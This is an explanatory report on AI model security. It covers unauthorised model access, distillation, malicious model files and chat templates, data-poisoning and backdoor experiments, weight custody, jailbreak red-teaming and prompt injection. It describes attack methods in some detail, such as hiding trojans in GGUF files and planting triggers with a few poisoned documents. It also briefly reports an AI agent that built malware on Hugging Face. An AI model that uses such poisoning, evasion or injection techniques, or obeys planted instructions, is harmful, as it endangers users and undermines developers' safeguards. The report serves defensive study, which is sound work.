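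The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. It could still use the model when Bloomberg published its report on April 21, two weeks after the launch. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks and described its motive as curiosity. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or spread beyond the vendor's environment.

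According to the published account, the group could send prompts to Mythos and read its answers but did not obtain the weights, although the headline word "leaked" suggests that a copy of the model got out. Anthropic or its vendor could stop the group from using the model by cancelling its access, which would not have worked if the group had downloaded the weights.

This was not a jailbreak either, because the group did not need to talk the model out of a refusal to get in. It found an address and had a contractor's help, and from then on the model could answer its prompts as it would an approved partner's. Better refusal training might have limited what the group could do with Mythos, but would not have kept the group out. For that, the vendor needed to check who was sending each request, so that knowing the address was not enough without permission. RAND's levels are relevant to this weakness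 because SL3 requires a developer's suppliers to be as secure as the developer itself.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such an incident "was bound to happen", since thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. That is a good argument against relying on a long list of trusted users. Lindner also inferred that China must already have breached the model. The incident is not evidence of that, and using Mythos in the same way would not give a foreign agency a copy of the model.

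LLMjacking is also unauthorised use, and Greig reports that Google's investigators handled cases in finance, retail, technology and transport during 2026. The person at risk in LLMjacking is the account holder, who may be charged for the usage. The Discord group bypassed Anthropic's decision about who could be trusted with the model, which put the potential targets of a cyberattack at risk.

### How distillation works

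A company that wants to distil a rival's model writes many prompts, sends them through ordinary accounts and saves the replies. It then trains its own model to produce similar replies to similar prompts. The new model has its own weights, and the company can run it without the rival's permission.

*Inference-Layer Security* (Lee, 2026) distinguishes two ways of choosing the prompts. One is to work through a field topic by topic until the answers cover it. The other is to give the model complex tasks that require tools and record the sequence of actions it takes, so that another model can imitate them.

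Lee also cites a disclosure by Anthropic, which attributed about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The company said they were collecting Claude's written reasoning as training data. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched to it within 24 hours. The accounts averaged roughly 670 exchanges each, which may not look unusual for a busy programmer.

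Securing the weight files does not prevent any of this, because the distiller never accesses them and instead collects the text that the provider sends to customers. Even if a company stored its weights on an isolated network and capped the outgoing data rate, a distiller could still collect answers as long as the company sold them. RAND therefore lists distillation as a separate route of attack. The SL3 measures include a limit on how many requests one set of credentials can make, though someone with thousands of accounts can spread the requests among them. Thieves can also use other people's accounts, as OpenCode and CommandCode believe happened in October.

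The defence therefore depends on recognising suspicious customers. Lee argues that a single prompt reveals almost nothing and that a provider should look at whole sessions, including their timing, the build-up of refusals and any devices or addresses that accounts share. No public collection of labelled attacks exists, so Lee simulated the traffic of an imaginary AI company and trained a detector on it. The detector was scored on a measure that reflects both false alarms and missed attacks, where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.993 against the simulation's true answers. The same detector scored 0.313 against the incomplete and error-prone labels that a real company's staff would have, so a company could have a good detector and be unable to tell.

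Telling one kind of abuse from another was harder. Lee's best method averaged 0.489 out of 1 across the types, which included distillation, jailbreaks and stolen credentials. Mistakes matter because Lee would send distillation cases to a company's lawyers, jailbreaks to its trust and safety team and stolen credentials to its security staff. These results come from simulated traffic, and real distillers may behave differently. An honest researcher who asks thousands of systematic questions can also look like a distiller.

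### Is distillation theft?

Distillation is an ordinary technique that a developer can use to make a smaller, cheaper model from its own large one. RAND even considered it as a possible way to protect weights, but found too little evidence to recommend it.

The Claude case is distinctive because, according to Anthropic, the three companies used fraudulent accounts to obtain the answers. Calling this theft makes the complaint less clear, because the developer still has sole possession of its weights. There is some case for the word, since RAND's study groups mimicry of weights with copying them, and Lee describes the loss as a competitor bringing the provider's extracted capability to market. Suitable remedies are checks on customers, limits on use and legal action against those who lie to get an account.

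Anthropic's count of exchanges also does not measure how much the three companies' models improved by training on them.

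## Tampering with weights, training data and model files

Some attackers want to change what a model's users get, rather than steal a copy of the model. News reports often call the result a "malicious model", which can mean two different things. The download may contain a program that runs on the victim's computer, in which case the weights can be harmless or missing. Or the download may contain only weights and load safely, but someone has trained those weights to make the model misbehave when a certain phrase or situation comes up.

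Hiding a malicious program in a model download is an ordinary software supply-chain attack. Virus scanners, safer file formats and limits on what new software can access help against it, but not against a backdoor in the weights, because a backdoored model runs the same code as a clean one.

### Files that attack the computer

A model on Hugging Face is a folder containing weights, configuration files and sometimes Python code, which developers include when their model has an unusual design. The loading software runs that code if the user turns on the "trust_remote_code" option. On November 24, 2026, the security company JFrog found a fake version of a small Llama model that exploited this option. Its configuration file pointed to the attacker's code, which stole passwords and keys before the software had read any weights.

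ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the fake model was built by an AI agent running on ARTEX, the attack framework also found in the intrusion Wiz traced. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the malicious code ran on the agent's own machine and sent its access key and database password to Hugging Face, where JFrog could read them. Five hours later, the same account came back under a new name with a model that had no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories that day, and JFrog found no real victim.

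Two days later, a security researcher found a more elaborate case. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the site and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. All five were GGUF files, the usual format for models that people run on their own computers. A GGUF file contains a header, a table giving the position of each block of weights, and then the weights themselves. Loading software reads only the blocks listed in the table, so an attacker can add anything after the last block and the model will still load and answer normally.

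In the campaign that Düzgün calls Mir2k, the uploader used this space to hide a Windows trojan at the end of two models advertised as uncensored. The trojan lets an outsider control the computer. In one file the uploader put half a megabyte of filler after the trojan, so that a scanner checking only the last few kilobytes would miss it. In the other, the uploader compressed the trojan, which removed the patterns that virus scanners recognise.

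The trojan could not start by itself, since no software reads that part of the file. On November 26 the uploader rewrote the models' chat templates. A chat template is a small script that arranges the system prompt, the conversation so far and the user's new message into the text the model reads. The new templates added an instruction to begin every answer with a line of commands for the user to run. Running that line extracted the trojan from the model file and started it. A second uploader targeted coding agents. When the user's message contained a trigger phrase, the template inserted a fake system instruction to download and run a script, which an agent with command-line access might carry out on its own.

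Five models out of 3.27 million is a low rate. The download count probably overstates the harm, though Düzgün's title refers to "victims". Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before November 26 got the trojan without the instruction that starts it, and later users still had to run the command. Hugging Face had blocked all five models by November 29, according to Dobler (2026) in *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware*.

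Chat templates make harmful code harder to distinguish from harmful weights. The Mir2k models behaved as the attacker wanted even though their weights were unchanged, so retraining them would be wasted effort. Replacing the template and cutting off the extra bytes repairs them, and Düzgün's free tool does both without changing the weights. Switching to the safetensors format would solve only half of the problem. Software for that format won't load a file that contains extra data beyond the declared weights, but safetensors models keep their chat template in a separate file, which an attacker can rewrite just as easily.

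The software around a model can also carry harmful code. Lee cites a March 2026 case in which attackers put a credential stealer into releases of LiteLLM, a library for sending requests to many companies' models, and Trivy, a tool that checks software for security flaws. The attackers collected secrets for Amazon's cloud and GitHub, which also gave them access to AI systems. To defend against such attacks, Lee recommends listing every component in a product, signing releases and using reproducible builds, which let other people compile the same source code and check that they get the same program. Lee lists no remedy for poisoned data or altered weights that a company can apply once the model is running.

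### The 250-document experiment

If a few pre-training documents always follow an odd phrase with the same kind of text, the model learns to associate the two. This has little effect on the model's answers until somebody types the phrase.

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. Poisoning would then get harder as models grow, because larger models train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

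The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that makes efficient use of computing power, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

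Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would produce normal text until the trigger appeared, and then nonsense. The behavior is harmless, and the researchers could measure it during pre-training, before a model has learned to follow instructions or refuse them. They used perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

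The attack did not work with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise was above 200 at every model size. The largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect them.

The team found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a model to behave in a more worrying way. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers raised the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard tests, so a developer would have had no reason to suspect them from test scores alone.

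The researchers in the pre-training study did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, they planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it. More complicated behaviors, such as sabotaging code only for certain customers, may need more examples. Banerjee and Aarne read the result as suggesting that a small number of documents can poison a model of any size. That may be right, but the largest model in the study was far smaller than today's leading models.

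### The odds of finding the poison

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter takes 260 billion tokens. The poison was therefore about 0.00016% of the training text, or one token in roughly 620,000.

Suppose the 260 billion tokens came from 260 million documents, and an auditor reads one million of them at random. Each poisoned document has a 1 in 260 chance of being in the sample. The chance that the sample misses all 250 is (259/260)^250, or about 38%, so the auditor has about a 62% chance of drawing at least one. To raise that to 95%, the auditor would have to read about 3.1 million documents. The auditor must also recognise the poisoned text, which is easier when a page breaks into gibberish than when it contains subtly insecure code, because much of the other code on the internet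 looks similar.

Software can check every document, though not perfectly. Banerjee and Aarne consider a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text. An attacker would have to plant 250,000 documents to get 250 past it. That would be only about 0.0004% of the 100 trillion tokens they imagine for a very large model's training set, so they conclude that even extraordinarily accurate filters let enough poison through. But the percentage understates how hard the attack would be. One person can post 250 documents in an afternoon, while 250,000 would take an organised effort that somebody might notice. The calculation also leaves out the good text that filters throw away along with the bad, which makes the model worse.

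### Poison that looks clean

Some poisoned examples rely on subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's output picks up a trait that the output never mentions, so a filter has nothing to find. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) turned this into an attack in *Phantom Transfer* that works on several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Their poison is a set of ordinary-looking instructions and answers. They taught models to favour Ronald Reagan and Catholicism, among other things, and filtered out any mention of them, as they explain in a follow-up post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*. Defenders who knew exactly how the team had placed the poison still could not filter it out. Having a different model rewrite every example did not stop the attack either.

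This attack seems harder to carry out than planting the 250 web pages. It needs poisoned fine-tuning data, and Banerjee and Aarne point out that developers get most of their fine-tuning data from private sources, so the attacker would usually need an insider. Banerjee and Aarne also suspect that companies check this data less carefully than text from the web.

Adding clean data can make data poisoning more effective, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed in *Homeopathic Learning*. They told a small model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 resulting lists, which served as the poison, contained no German words. When they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these lists alone, it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction to the training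 data, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and still used English with everyone else. Longer training on the poison alone did not have this effect, and twenty times as much poison produced German in at most 4% of answers.

The likely explanation is that in the poisoned lists two things always occur together, the number task and the name Michael. With nothing to separate them, the model ties the German habit mostly to the number task, and the habit doesn't show up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists have the number task without the habit, so the model connects the habit to the name instead. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula for the share of the trait that appears when someone uses the trigger in conversation:

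L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qN))

P is the number of poisoned examples and N the number of clean ones. The value of q runs from 0, when the clean data is unrelated to the poison, to 1, when it is the same task without the trigger. The constants a and c reflect how strongly training resists tying the trait to the task and to the trigger. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and rises to 76% when 100,000 closely matching clean ones are added. If the clean data is unrelated, L stays at 3%. In the experiment, replacing the clean number lists with general instructions likewise removed the German answers. The researchers chose the constants to illustrate the idea, so the similarity between these figures and the measured ones does not test it.

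The team also tested a harmful trait, using poisoned examples that showed a model cheating on small tasks under a system prompt whose only instruction was to pass the grading. Under that prompt, the original model gave misaligned answers to 4.3% of unrelated questions. Training on the poisoned examples alone raised this to 6.7%, and training on a mixture with 80% clean examples raised it to 15.7%. Under a normal system prompt the rate hardly changed, so an evaluator who used only normal prompts would have missed the problem.

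These experiments used two small language models and an image classifier, and the researchers created the poisoned data themselves. They tested fine-tuning of the language models but not pre-training, where Souly and colleagues found that extra clean text made little difference. A company that buys fine-tuning data from several suppliers should test the combined data, because batches that pass their own tests can still create a backdoor together.

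### The text that DeepSeek R1 may have learned from

The best-known claim of poisoning outside the laboratory concerns R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) describes how Pliny, who is known online for breaking models' guardrails, had published on GitHub a collection of jailbreaks for more than 25 models. Months later, a user could get R1 to drop its restrictions by asking it to look up what Pliny's account had written about "liberating" AI models and then to liberate itself. The trick worked without an internet connection, so *Poison in the Pipeline* concludes that R1 had learned it from the GitHub collection during training.

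Banerjee and Aarne cite this as a successful backdoor and as proof that attacks on integrity are already happening, but the evidence is weaker than that. Figueroa and Pliny inferred the cause from the model's behavior and did not inspect DeepSeek's training data. R1 may well have been trained on the collection, but it may also have learned of Pliny's reputation from news and social media, or it may simply have been easy to jailbreak with a confident request. Running the same prompt with an invented name in place of Pliny's would have helped distinguish these explanations. Even if the collection was the cause, nobody has shown that DeepSeek did anything worse than collect public text carelessly, and the suspicion that Chinese developers plant backdoors in their own models needs separate evidence.

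Pliny made a similar claim about another Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max, and The Stack covered it in *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*. By Pliny's own account, the model found the planted text through its search tool while answering, so this was a prompt injection, although some observers called it poisoning too. The weights were unchanged, and Alibaba could have stopped the attack by blocking the page. Blocking a page doesn't remove text that a model has already absorbed into its weights during training.

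### Hashes, signatures and records

Because cleaning a poisoned model is so difficult, many proposals focus on showing where a model came from. The simplest tool is the hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if even one number in the weights changes. But a hash is only as trustworthy as its source, because someone who posts a doctored model on a convincing fake page can post its hash there too.

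A digital signature addresses this. The publisher combines the file's hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the result with a matching public key. A valid signature proves that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file, but not that the model is clean. If a developer unknowingly trains on poisoned web pages and then signs the model, every user will see a valid signature on a backdoored model. The Mir2k uploader could have signed the two infected files, and the signatures would have correctly identified the uploader as their source.

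Signatures and hashes work best against substitution. Banerjee and Aarne worry about an attacker who trains a poisoned version of a model elsewhere, then uses it to replace the real one on the developer's servers. They recommend signing the model at each stage of development and regularly comparing the running copy with the approved one. Cruder tampering, such as setting some weights to zero or adding random noise, causes a sudden drop in performance that a developer who keeps earlier versions can see. Hashes help much less during training, because the weights change at every step and there is no approved version to compare them with.

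Provenance records document a model's training data. For web text, Banerjee and Aarne suggest storing the address and collection date. For text written by another model, the developer should record which model wrote it, because subliminal learning works best between closely related models. A log of every filter and edit would show who changed the data afterwards. A developer who discovers a backdoor could use these records to find its source and identify other models trained on that source. The records would not have revealed the poison in advance, because a poisoned page also has an address and a date.

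### Releasing weights only to approved hardware

A more ambitious scheme, the Weight Custody Manifest, ties the weights to particular machines. The company OPAQUE released it in September 2026 as an open standard for developers whose customers want to run a closed model on their own servers. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the weights stay encrypted until the customer's machine proves that it meets conditions the developer has approved.

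The proof goes through a key broker, a service that holds the decryption key. The customer's server requests a single-use challenge from the broker. Security hardware in the server's processor then signs a statement that includes the challenge and a fingerprint of the running software. The broker checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the approved list. If both checks pass, the broker encrypts the key so that only this server can read it. The server must renew its permission at set intervals. If it doesn't, it must stop running the model and erase the key.

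The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* includes a small trial by Imran Siddique, an executive at OPAQUE. A server with the approved software received the key, and one with modified software did not. Siddique used simulated evidence and a placeholder key, so the trial showed that the decision rule works, but not that the hardware keeps a key secret. The standard's 91 public tests have the same limitation and skip the cryptographic checks on graphics processors. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on real processors from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel. Pogorelec notes that the broker cannot distinguish genuine signatures from those of an attacker who has physically extracted a processor's signing key, a weakness that no such test would reveal.

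As Siddique told Pogorelec, the standard "protects the model from the customer" by keeping the weights secret in buildings the developer does not control. The manifest names the exact weights and can link to their publisher's signature, so the parties have a record of which model they agreed on. But if that model has a backdoor, the broker will still release the key to it. Siddique makes a similar point about the approved software, which may still have a function that exports the weights.

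### How well backdoor detection works

Once a user has confirmed that a model is genuine, the only further check is to examine the model itself. In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models from open-weight models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, then tried to recover the triggers. They assumed the defender has the weights but not the training data, which an attacker may have deleted and an outside auditor may never have had.

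The defender also knows the attacker's goal, such as switching off refusals. Hughes and colleagues argue that detection is impossible without this knowledge, because every model responds to countless harmless phrases that work like triggers. For example, "Respond Spanish:" reliably changes a model's behavior.

One method tried 12,000 random tokens and a list of likely triggers, one at a time. In most models the planted trigger scored highly, but so did many other words, because the crude training had made the models easy to jailbreak in general. Two automated searches, which adjust a phrase step by step until the model stops refusing, found ordinary jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. The best method measured how strongly each word disturbed the weights that produce refusals, and it found the trigger 42% of the time.

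An auditor does not always need to find the trigger, though. Hughes and colleagues could easily tell that something about these models was odd, and an unexplained weakness to jailbreaks might be enough reason to reject one. But they consider their own backdoors unrealistically clumsy. A careful attacker would avoid such side effects and might use a situation as the trigger, which no list of words would contain. The 42% figure is therefore probably optimistic for a serious attack.

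Banerjee and Aarne accept that developers may never be certain a model is clean, and recommend precautions for using it anyway. An organisation can record what the model does, limit the systems it can reach and have people review sensitive actions. It can also buy models from several developers and use them to check one another's work, since an attacker is unlikely to have planted the same backdoor in all of them.

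### The case for an integrity standard

Banerjee and Aarne argue that policymakers have paid too little attention to integrity. Companies already work hard on availability because they lose customers when their services go down. RAND's security levels cover secrecy, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no comparable framework for integrity. They want the US standards agency, NIST, to write voluntary standards that cover secrecy and integrity together, with three levels that correspond to RAND's SL3, SL4 and SL5. The lowest would protect against insiders and criminal groups of about ten people with up to $1 million. The highest would protect against a state that assigns 1,000 people and close to $1 billion to an attack. Developers would track the origin of their data, require several people to approve a new model before release, and verify that the model they serve is the one they approved.

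The argument has little evidence of real attacks behind it. The only case "in the wild" that Banerjee and Aarne cite is R1, and their most detailed example is a hypothetical Chinese operation against a coding model in 2028. Hugging Face has seen no sign that its July 2026 intruder altered public models, as Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) also reported. Düzgün's scan of the whole site found no altered weights either, but Düzgün was looking for doctored templates and hidden bytes and would not have noticed a backdoor in the weights.

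With detection this poor, the lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that none exist, though it doesn't suggest that they do. Nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a leading developer's closed model weights either, yet RAND's security levels still have wide support. A policymaker who dismisses integrity because there are no confirmed incidents would have to dismiss much of the work on secrecy for the same reason.

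Motive is a better reason to treat them differently. A thief who copies the weights has a working model, but someone who plants text on the web cannot know whether a developer will collect it, whether it will pass the filters or whether later training will erase it. Banerjee and Aarne call this "spray and pray" and doubt that criminals would find it profitable. They expect states to be the main attackers, especially once armed forces and governments depend on AI, so the case for their standard depends largely on a forecast of what states will do.

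Some of the measures are worth adopting even if the forecast is wrong. Signed releases and approval by several people also protect against tampered software, which attackers used against LiteLLM and Trivy in 2026. Other proposals would be expensive and useful mainly against a sophisticated saboteur. One is to store a complete record of every step of training, which Banerjee and Aarne admit would probably overwhelm a developer's storage. Another, which needs more research, is to make training runs exactly repeatable so that an auditor can check them.

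Banerjee and Aarne also want the government to pay for staged attacks on AI companies. Intelligence agencies would try to break into the companies' computers, and private security firms would try to poison models on separate test systems. Banerjee and Aarne are unsure how anyone could stage a realistic poisoning of pre-training data, because the poison would have to survive all the later training before the testers could tell whether it had worked. If the testers tried it on a real model and succeeded, the developer might have to restart the training run.

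## Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Jailbreaks and prompt injections happen while the model is in use and need only its ordinary input, whereas poisoning a model or tampering with its files has to happen before the victim uses it. The attacker writes text that gets the model to give an answer or take an action that it shouldn't. The weights don't change, so the hash of the model file still matches. The servers also work correctly, accepting a request from a valid account and returning the result. An investigator who looked only for intruders and altered files would find nothing wrong.

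The effect of a jailbreak or prompt injection usually ends with the conversation. McHugh describes an exception in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026), where an assistant may save planted instructions in its memory or a settings file and read them again later. Deleting the saved instructions fixes the problem without retraining the model.

### When the user is the attacker and when the user is the victim

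In a jailbreak, the attacker is the model's user, and the people at risk are outsiders, such as the owner of a computer the user plans to break into. In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim, because a model that follows the attacker's hidden instructions can use whatever access the user has given it.

McHugh draws a related distinction between "alignment bypass," which means overcoming a model's training to refuse, and "capability abuse," which means getting the model to use permissions it already has. EchoLeak, a flaw researchers found in Microsoft's Copilot assistant in 2025, mainly involved capability abuse. An attacker could send the victim an email containing hidden instructions. When Copilot later retrieved that email while answering one of the victim's questions, the instructions could make it send out private data it was working with. Copilot was allowed to read that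 data, so the attacker had no refusal to overcome, and training Copilot to refuse every question about weapons would not have prevented the attack.

The two attacks also call for different responses. Suspending a jailbreaker's account stops the attacker, at least for a while, but suspending the account affected by a prompt injection locks out the victim, and the attacker may not have an account at all.

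However, the terms are not settled. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. This grouping has some logic, because both attacks use text to override a developer's instructions. But if a company is told only that prompt injection is its biggest risk, it cannot tell whether to monitor its users or the documents they open.

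An injection can also harm people other than the user. Rescorla cites a 2025 search that found hidden instructions in 18 scientific papers, some of them telling any AI reviewer to give a positive review. If a model followed those instructions, it would mislead the reviewer relying on it and disadvantage researchers with competing papers.

### How developers layer guardrails

The first layer is refusal training, whose effects are stored in the model's weights. A developer can also add safety instructions to the system prompt. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on its own website, such instructions improved the model's handling of harmful requests. Classifiers then check the user's input, the model's output or both, and can stop an answer partway through.

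Account monitoring works more slowly and looks for patterns across many requests. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts that its automated safeguards and investigators had found breaking its rules on cyberattacks. Some developers also limit who can use a model. Anthropic, for example, still requires organisations to apply for access to Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

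Jailbreaking a bare model does not show that the same trick works on the finished product, which may have additional safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model, tested as a coding and computer-use agent without the extra safeguards it has in production, refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Yet Anthropic rates the cyber safeguards around the finished product as about as robust as those on Fable 5.1.

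All of these layers can fail, partly because developers train most of them on examples instead of writing exact rules. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that training only approximates the boundary between what a model should answer and what it should refuse. Better examples improve the approximation, but some harmful requests will still get through, and an attacker can keep trying until one does. Rescorla adds that a model may respond differently to the same prompt at different times, so a refusal during testing does not guarantee a refusal later.

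Guardrails also lack information about the person asking. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four groups, from clearly harmful to clearly benign. One of the middle groups includes writing code that exploits a flaw, which professional testers routinely do with their clients' permission. That permission is what separates a tester from a criminal, and a classifier cannot verify it from the text of a request.

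Anthropic deals with this uncertainty by adding a safety margin, deliberately blocking some requests that are probably harmless. At the launch of Fable 5, the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A wider margin catches more attacks but also blocks more programmers who are trying to fix their own code.

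### Universal and non-universal jailbreaks

A universal jailbreak is a text or strategy that a user can reuse on many different forbidden requests. A non-universal jailbreak works on only one request or a few. CNAS gives "Do Anything Now" as an example of a universal jailbreak. In ChatGPT's early days, this prompt got the chatbot to answer requests about hacking, weapons and sexual content.

Some researchers require less breadth. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls a jailbreak universal if it consistently gets past the safeguards on most test questions in one domain, such as biological weapons. A news report of a "universal jailbreak" may therefore describe a method that doesn't work outside biology.

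A jailbreak's breadth matters because causing serious harm often takes many steps. Someone with a non-universal jailbreak may have to find a new one for each step, and every failed attempt gives the provider another chance to notice the attack.

A broad jailbreak can be fairly harmless if it unlocks only what people can easily find elsewhere. The draft severity scale Anthropic published in 2026 therefore rates jailbreaks on four factors: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic illustrates the first with Log4Shell, a dangerous flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else had would have been serious, but one that gets a model to do the same thing today scores zero, because every security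 scanner can already find it.

The scale is an early draft by a company whose products it would be used to judge. Anthropic and the US government had already disagreed in June 2026 about the severity of one Fable 5 jailbreak, to which the government responded with export controls.

### How well the defences held up in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic paid outside testers to attack several generations of the company's classifiers. The testers had to find a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An AI grader checked each answer against a list of criteria and counted it as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as an answer from a model without safeguards. The researchers recorded a "high-risk vulnerability" when one attack succeeded on more than five of the eight questions.

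The older system had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Some attackers got past it by breaking a request into pieces that looked harmless separately. Others had the model disguise its answer, which made it hard for the output classifier to recognize as harmful without seeing the question. An exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question, replaced the pair.

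This took more compute, so they added a lightweight first check. In the final version, a probe reads the model's internal activity as the model writes. The probe needs almost no extra compute because it reuses what the model has already computed, and it sends about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier.

| System | Testers' attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Normal requests refused | Computing cost (older system = 100) |
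|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and no attack got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions.

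The classifiers clearly need less compute, but it is unclear whether the final version is more robust than the two-stage classifier. At the two-stage system's rate, testers would have found about 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts on average. If discoveries were random, they would have found one or none about 48% of the time. Even at the older system's rate, the chance would have been about 12%. These figures are rough because one tester's attempts build on one another and the questions and rewards changed between rounds. The results are good evidence that Anthropic greatly reduced the compute its classifiers need without an obvious loss of protection.

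The results also depend on who is attacking. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and considerable effort.

Automated attacks improved soon afterwards. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which needs no access to a model's weights. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that it got 92% to 100% of a set of harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's deployed classifier, with less than a 5% loss of capability. Earlier jailbreaks had made models' answers worse, which gave defenders some reassurance. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a difficult science test, but only 49% and 32.3% under two of the attacks that Cunningham and colleagues examined.

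The institute has also tested models for developers. In April 2026, according to CNAS, the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. It developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours, and within days it extended that jailbreak to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent.

Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5, reported by SC Media, gave more favourable results. The safeguards blocked every offensive cyber task when nobody tried to evade them. In a harder test, an automated attacker had up to 400 turns and could go back and try something else after each block. It succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple and unlike real attacks.

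The 5.4% rate is the share of automated attempts that succeeded, and six hours is how long a skilled team needed for its first success. The two figures are consistent because a safeguard can stop most attempts and still fail against a persistent team.

In September, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Opus 5.5 and said it had temporarily widened the safety margin. "Critical" is the top level of its draft scale, so the finding does not rule out less serious jailbreaks.

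### Why models confuse instructions with data

Prompt injection is possible because instructions and data reach the model in a single stream. Developers put markers between the two, but Rescorla explains that these are not enough to keep the model from confusing them. The model has learned that text after a certain marker is usually data, but a cleverly written document can still cause it to treat that text as instructions.

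Databases have a similar problem. Suppose a website asks for a customer's name and pastes the reply into a command written in SQL, a language for querying databases. In an attack called SQL injection, someone types part of a command instead of a name, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the reply separately, so the database treats the reply as a value whatever it contains.

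In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that it is dangerous to expect a similar repair for language models. A database handles commands and values differently, so a programmer can enforce the separation. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far and has no separate place for data. David C therefore thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as completely as SQL injection.

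Training can still make prompt injection less likely to succeed. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on a prompt injection test from the company Gray Swan. Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in its system card, although Anthropic also found it more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

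A low failure rate protects less than it appears to when attackers can try repeatedly. Suppose an email assistant obeys one in 1,000 hostile messages. If an attacker sends 1,000 different messages, each with the same independent chance of success, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Repeated attempts don't give an attacker this advantage against a parameterised query.

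### Limiting what the system may do

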